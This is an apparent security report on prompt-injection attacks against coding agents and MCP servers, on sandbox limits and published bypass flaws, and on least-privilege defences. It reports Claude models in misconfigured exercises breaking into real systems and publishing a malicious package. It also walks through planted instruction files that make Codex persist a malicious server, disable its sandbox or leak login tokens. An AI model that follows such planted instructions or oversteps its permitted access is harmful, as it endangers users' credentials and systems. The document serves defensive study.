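The planted file contained instructions for Codex to add an MCP server to its settings, which apply to every Codex session on the computer. Like the entries for local servers in the OX Security dispute, the new entry contained a command for the client to run at start-up. This command installed the malicious package.

The effects of a successful prompt injection often end with the session, because the hostile text is only in that session's context. A command added to Codex's settings remains afterwards. Codex reads these settings each time it starts, whichever project the user opens, and runs the command without consulting the model, so the attack works even if the model would recognise it the second time.

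A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent encounters a hostile file in each of 20 sessions and follows its instructions 5% of the time. If the agent can't change its settings, an average of one session goes wrong. If it can, every session after the first mistake goes wrong too. The chance that session k goes wrong is then 1 − 0.95^k, and these chances add up to an average of almost eight sessions out of 20.

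Deleting the planted file does not undo the damage. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) advises users to remove the changed settings by hand and replace their tokens. Few users are likely to check those settings, since the later sessions take place in other folders and seem unrelated to a download.

An agent with this kind of access may also be able to loosen its own restrictions. According to David, the planted file contained instructions for Codex to start a second session with confirmation prompts and the sandbox switched off. Such safeguards offer little protection if the agent can turn them off by following instructions in text it reads.

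Forever Security found a related weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code, using an instruction file its researchers had written. The file asked the agent to change a project's settings so that Claude Code sent its requests to what the file called a company gateway but was really the researchers' server. Each request contained the user's login token, so the server's operator could take over the account. The server could also answer in place of the real model and send the agent commands to run. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. The researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex, but the figures for the two agents come from different attacks and are not directly comparable.

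One of the researchers told BleepingComputer that people start agents in the Downloads folder to tidy it up or to do something with a new file. Tidying up requires permission to read and move files in that folder, but Codex could also edit its machine-wide settings and install software from the internet. This attack would have failed if a sandbox had blocked Codex from editing those settings, because the installation command was in the new settings entry. A different file could still have persuaded Codex to install the package directly, which could have done harm even if Codex never ran the command again. To prevent that, the user would also have had to deny Codex permission to install packages.

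### Whether OpenAI has anything to fix

Forever Security argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This is reasonable for instruction files in general, because developers rely on agents to follow them.

But an agent can follow a project's guidelines without permission to change settings that affect its behavior in every other project, so OpenAI could block such changes or require the user to approve them separately. OpenAI could also refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder, or ask the user again whether to trust a folder when an unfamiliar instruction file appears in it. Cursor already asks again when an MCP entry changes.

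*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* found no public response from OpenAI to the research as of 2 November 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic generally advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. That would avoid this attack, but the protection depends on users' habits.

OpenAI did respond to an earlier report from the chip company NVIDIA about a different attack on Codex. In that attack, a compromised software library wrote an `AGENTS.md` file that made Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave it out of the summary of changes. OpenAI concluded that this did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised library. That reasoning is sound for NVIDIA's case, where the attacker's code was already running before Codex read the file, but it does not apply to the Downloads folder case, where the attacker starts with only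 a text file and needs Codex to turn it into running code.

### Remote servers without authentication

The developers in these cases gave their agents specific permissions, though overly broad ones, but many remote MCP servers don't check who is calling at all. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233 of them (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 30.45% used OAuth. The remaining 29% apparently relied mostly on fixed tokens or keys, which work for anyone who has a copy until the operator revokes them.

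The researchers examined a random selection of the servers without authentication and found that such servers can expose sensitive data. Operators also cannot give different users different permissions, because the server cannot tell them apart. Some servers, such as one that searches public documentation, may not need a login.

The problem in the GitHub leak was how much the token allowed. Authentication alone would not have prevented the leak, because GitHub could already identify the token's owner. A login protects a server from strangers who call it directly, but if a stranger's text misleads an authorised user's agent, a narrower token limits what the agent can do.

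By this count, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth sign-in, compared with 91.8% in the smaller survey *Exposed by Design*. The difference may come from how and when the researchers looked for servers. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one measurement had disappeared from the next one, within three days. Some servers in such surveys may therefore be short-lived experiments, and the percentages are weak evidence of how many people use an unprotected server.

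## The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox can limit what a misled agent does on the developer's own computer, much as a narrower token limits what it can do on someone else's service. The operating system blocks access outside the sandbox's limits, regardless of what the model outputs. Trail of Bits recommended a sandbox as the main defence for agents that run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both include one, but Claude Code users have to turn theirs on.

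### Default limits on files and the network

Anthropic's sandbox documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* give these defaults:

| | Claude Code, once the sandbox is on | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Commands can write to | The project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The project folder, temporary folders and folders the user adds |
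| Network access | Only to approved addresses, with none approved at first | None |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands | Shell commands and the agent's own file tools |
| Works directly on Windows | No | Yes |

For folders without version control, Codex recommends a stricter mode in which it can only read files unless the user approves more.

Some files in the project folder stay read-only because other programs take commands from them. Claude Code protects its own settings, the project's list of MCP servers, shell startup scripts, and Git's configuration. Codex protects its own settings folder and Git's entire data folder. A sandboxed command therefore could not change Git's configuration in the way Cyata's attack required. In Codex, however, even an ordinary Git commit has to run outside the sandbox.

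Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against the approved list. Codex users can turn on network access, but commands then have unrestricted access unless the user also enables a separate proxy, a step that is easy to overlook. OpenAI keeps a central list of permitted destinations for its own staff and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

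### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

On macOS, both agents use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. The agent supplies a set of rules, and the operating system's kernel applies them whenever a command opens a file or a network connection.

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, an open-source program that starts a command with a restricted view of the computer's files. Claude Code also gives the command a separate network environment with no connection to the computer's own. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks selected system calls. Both agents can use their Linux sandbox on Windows through WSL2, the current version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

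Windows had no suitable equivalent, as the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. OpenAI's first version used settings that directed programs' web traffic to a dead address. Any program could ignore those settings, so they offered little protection against hostile code. The Windows firewall would have been stronger, but its rules could not apply only to Codex's commands while they ran under the user's account.

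Codex now creates two extra Windows accounts and runs commands under them. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of these accounts, which Codex uses for commands that should not have network access. Setting this up requires administrator rights. OpenAI keeps the earlier design as a fallback, but OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that the fallback's network isolation is weaker.

### Running a project's tests

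Suppose a developer asks the agent to run a JavaScript project's tests. The model calls the shell tool with the command `npm test`, and the agent's software runs the command inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that every process the test program starts has the same limits. The tests read the source code and write a report to the project folder. The sandbox allows both actions, so Codex doesn't ask for approval. Claude Code doesn't either if the developer has chosen to let sandboxed commands run automatically.

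Then one test tries to download a sample file. The download is outside Codex's limits, so Codex prompts the developer for permission to use the network. In Claude Code's manual mode, the command waits while the developer decides whether to allow that address. A simple "yes" lasts for the rest of the session.

Another test needs a database that is already running on the developer's computer. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox does not let a command connect to it directly, so the test fails. The model may then try the command again outside the sandbox. What happens next depends on the permission mode:

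- In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer and labels the command "unsandboxed".
- In auto mode, a separate model evaluates the command.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without a prompt.

A rule that always allows `npm test` also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, so a developer who already has such a rule may see no prompt. Anthropic provides a setting that forbids these retries. Developers can instead list commands that should always run outside the sandbox, but this is risky for a script in the project folder, because Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

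Codex also needs approval before running a command outside its sandbox. The user can let a second model make these decisions, and it checks for dangers such as leaked data or weakened security settings.

The main convenience of a sandbox is fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer permission prompts in the company's internal use. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but fewer prompts may improve safety indirectly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. They approved about 93% of prompts, but that alone doesn't show they had stopped reading, since most requests are presumably harmless and even careful users would approve most of them.

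### What a hostile argument could still do

Now suppose that hidden instructions in the project make the model add an argument to the test command, and that the argument starts a program chosen by an attacker, as in one of Trail of Bits' attacks. A sandbox does not recognise the argument as hostile, but it applies the same limits to the attacker's program:

| What the program tries to do | Result under the default limits |
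|---|---|
| Change a script that runs when the user logs in | Blocked |
| Add an MCP server to the agent's user-wide settings | Blocked |
| Change the project's Git configuration | Blocked |
| Send data to an unapproved address | Blocked unless someone approves it |
| Read the user's SSH key | Usually allowed |
| Change or delete the project's source code | Allowed |
| Change a build script that the developer will run later | Allowed |

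The planted file in the Downloads folder contained instructions for Codex to make the kind of change in the second row. The last row shows a way for an attacker to run code outside the sandbox. If the developer runs the altered script in an ordinary terminal, it has all of the developer's access. OpenAI therefore warns users to treat scripts and build steps as sensitive.

The sandbox needs limits on both files and the network because each protects the other. With no network limit, the attacker's program could read the SSH key and send it out. With no file limit, it could alter a login script, which would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. A user can also weaken one limit by loosening the other, for example by letting commands write to a folder that contains installed programs.

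Anthropic tested a leak of this kind in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but asked for cloud passwords to be sent to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Model-based defences had little to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and connections can stop such an attack. But the Claude Code sandbox is off by default, and even when it is on, commands can read password files unless the user blocks access to those files. If the user turns on the sandbox without changing its other settings, only the network limit could prevent the leak.

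Despite the sandbox, an attacker can damage the project, and a command can print a secret it has read, which puts the secret in the model's context. *Beyond permission prompts* therefore overstates the protection when it says that the sandbox leaves a successful prompt injection "fully isolated".

Both products also let users restrict what commands can read. Claude Code can hide a password from a command that needs to use it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real password only in requests to approved addresses. A hostile command can still use the password at those addresses but can't copy it.

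### Local MCP servers run outside

In Claude Code, local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Codex's permission rules for sandboxed commands do not cover MCP servers either. OpenAI says these servers "use their own controls". It does not specify what a local server can access, but like local servers in general, it has the user's ordinary rights unless something else restricts it.

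These sandboxes would therefore do little to limit attacks through the flaws in the Figma server or in Anthropic's Git server. When the model passes a hostile argument to such a server, the server's own process acts on it, outside the limits on the agent's shell commands. A developer who has turned on the sandbox could easily and mistakenly assume that it covers every tool.

MCP servers can also get around the network limit. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent read an SSH key and passed it to the attacker's server as an argument. In Claude Code, neither the file-reading tool nor the MCP call would go through the sandbox, so only the permission rules for those tools could stop the leak. Codex always asks before it calls a tool that the server has labelled destructive, but a malicious server can omit the label.

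One solution is to put more of the system inside the boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a research preview, uses the same mechanisms as the built-in sandbox but can contain a single MCP server or all of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods. The invented `file_history` server could then run with access to one project and no network. The user first has to list the folders and addresses each program needs, which takes some work when there are several servers.

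Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. It moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine where they originally ran because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine's software changed, and sometimes needed programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software that the user installs, so whoever approves a server has to judge whether to trust it with that much access.

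### Containers and virtual machines

Claude Code's built-in sandbox and the local Codex sandbox restrict individual processes on the user's own system. A container gives an agent its own set of files, and the user chooses which of the computer's folders the agent can also access. A virtual machine isolates the agent further by running a separate operating system with its own kernel.

| Type | Separation | Main cost |
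|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Commands use the computer's kernel and can usually see most of its files | Little delay, but some development tools fail |
| Container | Separate files, though it normally shares the computer's kernel | Someone has to prepare and start the container |
| Virtual machine | Separate files and a separate kernel | A whole operating system has to start |

A flaw in the shared kernel could let an attacker escape a process sandbox or an ordinary container, so Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, also have their own kernel but are designed to start quickly. For code that runs in its chat application, Anthropic uses gVisor, which adds a layer between a container's programs and the real kernel. Anthropic ranks these options by overhead but publishes no start-up times or measurements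 of how much they slow commands.

Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine has the practical advantage of confining local MCP servers and file tools too. Anthropic tells users who switch off all permission prompts to use one of these or the sandbox runtime. But the agent can usually still write to the project folder, and any secret inside the boundary is exposed. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off the Codex sandbox inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex login.

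Stronger separation also makes an agent less convenient. For Codex, Wiesen rejected Microsoft's disposable virtual machine because the agent has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and because the Home editions of Windows don't include it. Cowork was at first unusable if its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

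Both companies offer to run the agent on their own computers instead. OpenAI's cloud service first installs the project's dependencies with network access. It then removes stored secrets before the agent starts, and keeps the agent offline unless the user allows otherwise. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in virtual machines and keep the user's GitHub token outside them. A hostile command run in the cloud cannot reach the files on the developer's computer, but it can still damage the agent's copy of the project.

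### Published flaws

At least six published flaws have let commands get around one of these sandboxes, and three of them involved file-system links. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that Codex followed links out of the project folder, and lists a fix. Claude Code had the same type of flaw, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), which affected all versions before 2.1.64, according to GitLab. The third flaw, in how Claude Code handled additional working copies of a Git project, combined links with incorrect path checks. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55607*. These flaws closely resemble the mistakes in Anthropic's Filesystem and Git servers.

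OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a bug in which Codex determined the writable folder from a path the model had supplied, so the model could in effect choose where it was allowed to write. The block on network access still worked, and OpenAI fixed the bug in version 0.39.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* describes a bug in Claude Code, fixed in version 2.1.2, that left one of its settings files unprotected against changes from inside the sandbox.

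The remaining flaw affected Claude Code's network limit. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that the flaw had existed since the network sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic found the problem before outside researchers reported it, and released the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026. It did not assign a CVE number or mention the flaw in the release notes, and Anomaly later did much the same with OpenCode. Users who had relied on the network limit to protect their passwords during those five months were not told that it might have failed.

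All six flaws were in the agents' own code, not in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Anthropic had a similar experience across its products, where the established isolation software held up but a proxy it had written itself failed.

### Permitted addresses and wrong settings

That proxy was part of Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in a user's folder got Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the approved list, so it let the upload through. Anthropic fixed this with another proxy that accepts only requests carrying the login token issued to that virtual machine.

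Other approved addresses carry the same risk. A developer may approve GitHub so the agent can download code, but GitHub also accepts uploads, including to accounts an attacker controls. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't tell a download from an upload. It also relies on the destination name the program gives, and Anthropic acknowledges that a hostile program may be able to reach other servers by giving an approved name. Approving fewer and more specific addresses reduces the risk, but the agent can still misuse any access it needs for its work.

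A sandbox also depends on its settings. If bubblewrap is missing on a Linux computer, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has changed a setting to make it stop. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits. Refusing is the safer default because a developer notices a refused command sooner than a missing restriction.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a much more serious configuration failure in the company's own tests. An outside partner had built exercises in which Claude models were supposed to break into practice targets. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to other people's real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published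 a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. No attacker had misled the models, and Anthropic partly blames the models' recklessness and their biased reading of evidence that the systems were real. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

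Users can test their sandbox before relying on it. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a harmless file outside the permitted folders. The attempt should fail. Claude has to run this test, because commands that users type into Claude Code themselves usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs any program in its sandbox, so users can check what it blocks without involving the model.

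## Least-privilege design in the NSA guidance and in research

A sandbox limits what programs can reach on one computer, but it does not limit what an agent can do elsewhere with a valid GitHub token, or stop the agent from passing a private file to a tool that is allowed to send email. These risks depend on which tools, credentials and permissions the agent has. In May 2026, the NSA published guidance for organisations that use the Model Context Protocol on how to limit these, and several research groups have built systems that enforce such limits automatically.

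### What the NSA recommends

The guidance places agents, tools, models and users in separate trust zones, with checks on data that crosses between zones. An organisation can group its tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. A weather tool can share a zone with other public services, while tools that open health records belong in a separate zone with explicit access control.

The NSA wants servers to check arguments against their context as well as their schema. Its example is a tool that does math for a model. An attacker changes a parameter called "context" so that the tool reads or writes files, while the formula and the answer look normal. A server that validated only the formula would miss this, so the check has to consider what the tool is for and what it can access.

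The NSA advises treating every tool call as potentially high-risk. It recommends running each tool in its own operating-system sandbox and explicitly denying each server access to any files or internal networks it does not need. Without explicit denial, a local server keeps all of the user's access, even if it only looks up documentation.

The guidance recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods. A rule about methods can allow downloads from a site while blocking most uploads to it, which a list of host names can't do. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt it to see the method.

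Logs should include the exact arguments of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, the recipient's address in the arguments was the only visible trace of the attack. Detailed logs are also sensitive, because a password that an agent leaks in an argument ends up in the log.

Organisations should also keep an inventory of their servers, with versions, patch history and known problems. The NSA suggests regularly scanning the internal network for unregistered servers.

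The NSA prefers local servers for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. But moving a server onto a developer's laptop can make code execution more damaging, so this advice is sound only when combined with the NSA's advice on sandboxing.

### Gaps in the protocol

The NSA partly blames MCP itself. The protocol does not define how to link a session to an identity, and it gives clients and servers no standard way to exchange roles, such as permission to read records but not delete them. It largely leaves developers to decide how tokens are renewed, revoked and reused. An approved server can often change what it does without being approved again. The protocol also offers only basic advice on logging and does not isolate one task's data from another's.

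The guidance refers to the November 2025 version of the protocol. The July 2026 version removed protocol-level sessions, so attackers can no longer steal a protocol session ID. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

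### What the current specification requires

These are the main rules on permissions, consent and trust in the July version:

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Servers control access to their tools | MUST |
| Servers that use authorisation accept only tokens issued for them | MUST |
| Clients distrust tool labels unless they trust the server | MUST |
| Clients request only the permissions they need | SHOULD |
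| Clients show users the arguments before a call | SHOULD |
| Clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| Clients log tool use | SHOULD |

Tokens carry named permissions called scopes, such as `files:read`. When a client contacts a protected server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes the request needs, and the client should ask for only those. If a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scope. The client can then request a token with more permissions.

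A client that follows this procedure can still get a token with far more access than it needs. If the server does not name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, this list is meant to contain only the minimum, but the Model Context Protocol security guide lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

Permissions also accumulate. When a client requests additional scopes, it includes those it requested before so that it does not lose any it still needs. The procedure has no step that removes a permission once the task that required it ends.

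The rule ties each token to one resource, which means a whole server. Other servers must reject the token, so a malicious server cannot use it elsewhere. The rule would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the misled agent used its token at GitHub, where it was valid for both public and private repositories.

In the overview of the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025) required hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the July rules for tools only recommend confirmation. According to Model Context Protocol's March blog post, a tool without labels is assumed by default to be able to make destructive changes and contact outside systems. If a client applies these defaults, a malicious server gains nothing by omitting a label, though it can still supply a false one.

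The July version also makes it easier to enforce limits outside the model. Every request to a remote server now includes the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between client and server can block certain tools without reading the rest of the message. A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, the database company Supabase mentions queries that would delete data as one use for this.

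### Six design requirements

The guidance, the specification and the earlier cases suggest six requirements for an agent's design.

A misled agent can do far less harm with narrow tools than with a general shell, and some agents, like Cline's issue sorter, never needed a shell. Narrow tools also make checks easier to write, because each parameter has a limited purpose.

**Credentials should be short-lived and limited to one resource**, which should be as small as the task allows, such as a single repository. The Model Context Protocol security guide points out that a stolen token with broad permissions exposes unrelated data, and that revoking it interrupts everything else that depends on it. A short lifetime also limits the damage when a company fails to revoke a token, as Cline did.

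**Permissions for each task.** *AGENTCAP* (2026) points out that agents often keep the same credentials for a whole session, even when they move on to a different task. It proposes instead giving an agent a capability, an unforgeable object that represents one specific permission. A separate gateway checks the capability before forwarding a call. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could still change the arguments of a permitted operation, so the gateway checks those too.

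A stored hash can detect a changed tool definition, but it may miss a change in what a permission allows. The Model Context Protocol security guide warns against changing what a scope allows without giving it a new version. If `files:read` once covered a single folder and now covers a whole drive, the tool definition and its hash may be the same as before. Server operators therefore have to announce such changes, and clients should ask the user for approval again.

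The protocol's rule for ordinary tool calls is weaker than its rule for one-click installation, since it states only that clients "SHOULD" show the inputs. It therefore does not forbid a dialog like Cursor's, which left out part of the call. Even when a prompt shows the whole call, few users will read thousands of characters of arguments. A client could at least highlight where the data is going and how much there is.

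**No session should combine untrusted text, private data and powerful tools.** Willison attributed the GitHub leak to a similar combination. Separating the sessions helps only if hostile instructions can't pass between them. For example, if an agent that reads bug reports from strangers sends a free-text summary to another agent that works on private code, the summary may contain an attacker's instructions. There is very little room for an attack if the first agent can only choose a category and a report number to send.

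### A redesign: repairing a failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test for the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion in a weather project. The agent has to read the code, change it, run the tests and propose the change on GitHub.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell, file editor, GitHub server | Read a file, edit a file, run tests, submit a proposal |
| Arguments | Any command, path or repository | Paths inside the project, a test file from a list, a title and a description |
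| Folders | Everything the developer can open | Reads the project; writes only to the source and test folders |
| Network | Unrestricted | None for the agent or the tests |
| Credentials | A long-lived GitHub token for all repositories, plus any keys on the computer | None within the agent's reach |

The developer installs the project's packages beforehand so the tests can run offline. After the developer approves the proposal, a separate program submits it with a token that expires after an hour and works for only one repository. The agent supplies the text of the proposal but can't read the token or choose the repository.

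The tool for running tests could have this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "run_tests",
  "description": "Run all tests or the tests in one file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["all", "test_units.py", "test_forecast.py"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["file"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

If the server enforces the schema, the agent can't pass an extra option or a path outside the project. But the agent can edit the test files, and `run_tests` executes whatever they contain, so an attacker who misleads the agent can have it write a malicious program as a test and run it. Restricting the arguments can't prevent this, because running changed code is the purpose of the tool. The tests therefore have to run in a sandbox that contains the project but no keys and has no network access.

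Suppose a comment in the source code contains hidden instructions to steal the developer's SSH key. In the original design, the agent could read the key and send it out with one shell command. In the new design, the file tool rejects the key's path. If the agent writes a test that tries to open the key, the sandbox blocks the attempt. The agent could still send stolen data out of the project in its proposal, but it has no access to the key.

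The attacker can still make the agent write malicious code. If the developer approves the proposal without noticing and then runs the program normally, that code has the developer's full access. Because the agent can't change certain files, such as build scripts and Git's configuration, there are fewer places to hide malicious code, but someone still has to review the rest.

The redesign also prevents some legitimate repairs. If the test fails because a package is missing or a build script is wrong, the agent has to stop and explain what it needs. The developer can then install the package or grant access to one more file. This is slower, but a request with a specific reason is easier to judge than a general request for shell access.

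### Progent

Writing such limits by hand for every task would take a lot of time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts the rules and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The system checks every call against the rules before the tool runs, and blocks calls that match no rule.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules only allow the agent to search for that email. The email turns out to contain a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. The policy then develops as follows:

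1. The language model proposes rules for reading emails and sending Slack messages. These allow new calls, so they need approval.
2. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes a rule that allows messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
3. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the injection deceives the model that writes the rules, it may propose a rule for sending email. That would be a new permission, so it needs approval again.
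4. If nobody approves the rule, Progent blocks the call that would send the email. The agent can still post the summary.

Progent decides whether an update needs approval with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow, the update is safe to apply without approval. The solver checks the rules themselves, so a deceived language model can't disguise a new permission as a restriction.

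The researchers tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agents remained about as useful as before and that only 6% of the rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

The protection depends on who approves new permissions. In the example, both requests came from the text of emails, but only one was legitimate. Refusing both would have stopped the agent from finishing its task, while accepting both would have let the attack through. A person has to compare each request with the original task, and can make mistakes.

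*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the rules when they update. The approval step in the current version of Progent largely answers this. The paper's other criticism, that Progent checks only tool calls, still applies, so an attacker can still manipulate the text of the agent's answer. An attacker can also misuse a permitted call, for instance by changing the content of the Slack message.

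### ChainCaps

Rules for individual calls can also miss harm that arises from a combination of calls. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches public figures for comparison, summarises both and emails the summary. The agent has permission for each step, but the salaries end up outside the company. The paper cites a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 agent applications.

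ChainCaps attaches a "budget" to every piece of data, which is the set of places the data may still go. When a tool combines data, the result may only go where all of its sources may go and where the tool's own policy allows. If the summarising tool adds no further limits, the calculation for the salary example is:

```
salaries:        {screen}
public figures:  {screen, email}
summary:         {screen} ∩ {screen, email} = {screen}
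```

The agent can show the summary to the user but can't email it. Further processing does not help an attacker, because an intersection never contains anything missing from one of the original sets. Someone with a good reason to send the summary can issue a signed, single-use permission for that specific request.

The same method can limit code execution, because running a command is one possible destination. A company could give text from web pages a budget that excludes running commands. ChainCaps would then block a command the agent derived from a web page, even if the agent had permission to use the shell for other purposes.

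ChainCaps works as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs to change. Because the proxy cannot detect which parts of the context influenced a tool argument, it treats every argument as possibly depending on everything the model has read so far. Without this rule, the share of attacks it blocked was 7 percentage points lower.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, with three runs of each:

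| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, all five models completed every harmless task, so the loss of usefulness in this test was small. The loss was much larger in a set of harder harmless scenarios, where ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of them. The assumption about context probably explains many of these errors, since one restricted document limits everything the agent does afterwards. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced wrongful blocks to 20%, which is still high for everyday work.

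ChainCaps also cannot track data inside a shell. If a script reads a secret and sends it out, the proxy detects only the call that started the script. Some of the attacks that still succeeded worked this way. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining ChainCaps with limits at a lower level, and mention AgentBound, which restricts what each server can access.

The results for ChainCaps and Progent are not comparable because their tests used different attacks and different definitions of success. Both systems reduced the attack success rate to a few percent, but neither test shows how well the system would withstand an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

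### Where defences are missing

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, examined 13 other defences for MCP, mostly scanners and gateways. They assigned each of 49 attack types to whichever of six layers of an MCP system could stop it earliest. For each defence, they judged what share of each layer's attacks it could address. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Layer | Best single defence | Average of all 13 |
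|---|---|---|
| Server directories and software supply | 100% | 26% |
| Server and tool execution | 50% | 24% |
| Model | 44% | 16% |
| Host application | 38% | 14% |
| Client software | 36% | 12% |
| Network connection | 50% | 8% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the host, the network connection and the software supply lack protection. Their figures support this for the host and the network, although the network figures are rough because that layer contains only four attacks. The supply layer has the best coverage, but most of it comes from a few products. Client software has less coverage than the host.

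These percentages describe what each defence should be able to do by design, and the survey did not test whether the defences work. For example, the survey counts Cisco's scanner as a defence against tool poisoning, but the scanner's text rules did no better than chance in another study's test. The survey credits only one of the 13 defences with addressing remote code execution at the host.

Weak coverage of the host matters for least privilege because the host has the user's request and receives the model's calls before they run. A server receives only the calls made to it, and a directory handles a tool before anyone has used it. Progent and ChainCaps, which are not among the 13, work between the agent and its tools and provide some of the missing coverage.

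### Objections

Some people approve prompts without reading them, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention as prompts became more frequent. This is a good reason to ask less often, which a least-privilege design makes possible. An agent that repairs a test never needs an SSH key, so the software can refuse access to one without asking anyone. The remaining questions could be rare. At Progent's 6% rate, a task with ten rule updates would need an average of 0.6 approvals. But AgentDojo mostly covers tasks like email, travel and banking, and a coding agent that discovers what it needs as it works would probably ask more often.

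Developers may also try to avoid prompts by requesting many permissions at the start. The Model Context Protocol security guide advises against this, partly because users tend to decline a long list of permissions. It recommends starting with low-risk permissions and asking for others when the agent first needs them.

Another objection, which the research supports, is that good policies take a lot of work. In one test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions of tools and data, but only 27.3% of attacks with naive descriptions. A company that installs such a system without putting work into its policies could wrongly believe it is protected.

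Some of this work can be shared or automated. A ChainCaps description covers a tool rather than a single task, so an organisation can write it once and reuse it. Jiang and colleagues also provide a program that finds common errors, such as overly broad permissions. For tools without a description, ChainCaps can use their names to predict which ones send data out or change something. In the researchers' tests, this method found all such tools but also flagged many harmless ones. A malicious server could supply a false description of itself, so the organisation still has to review descriptions from outside. A small team may find it more practical to remove tools and credentials than to write detailed rules for them.

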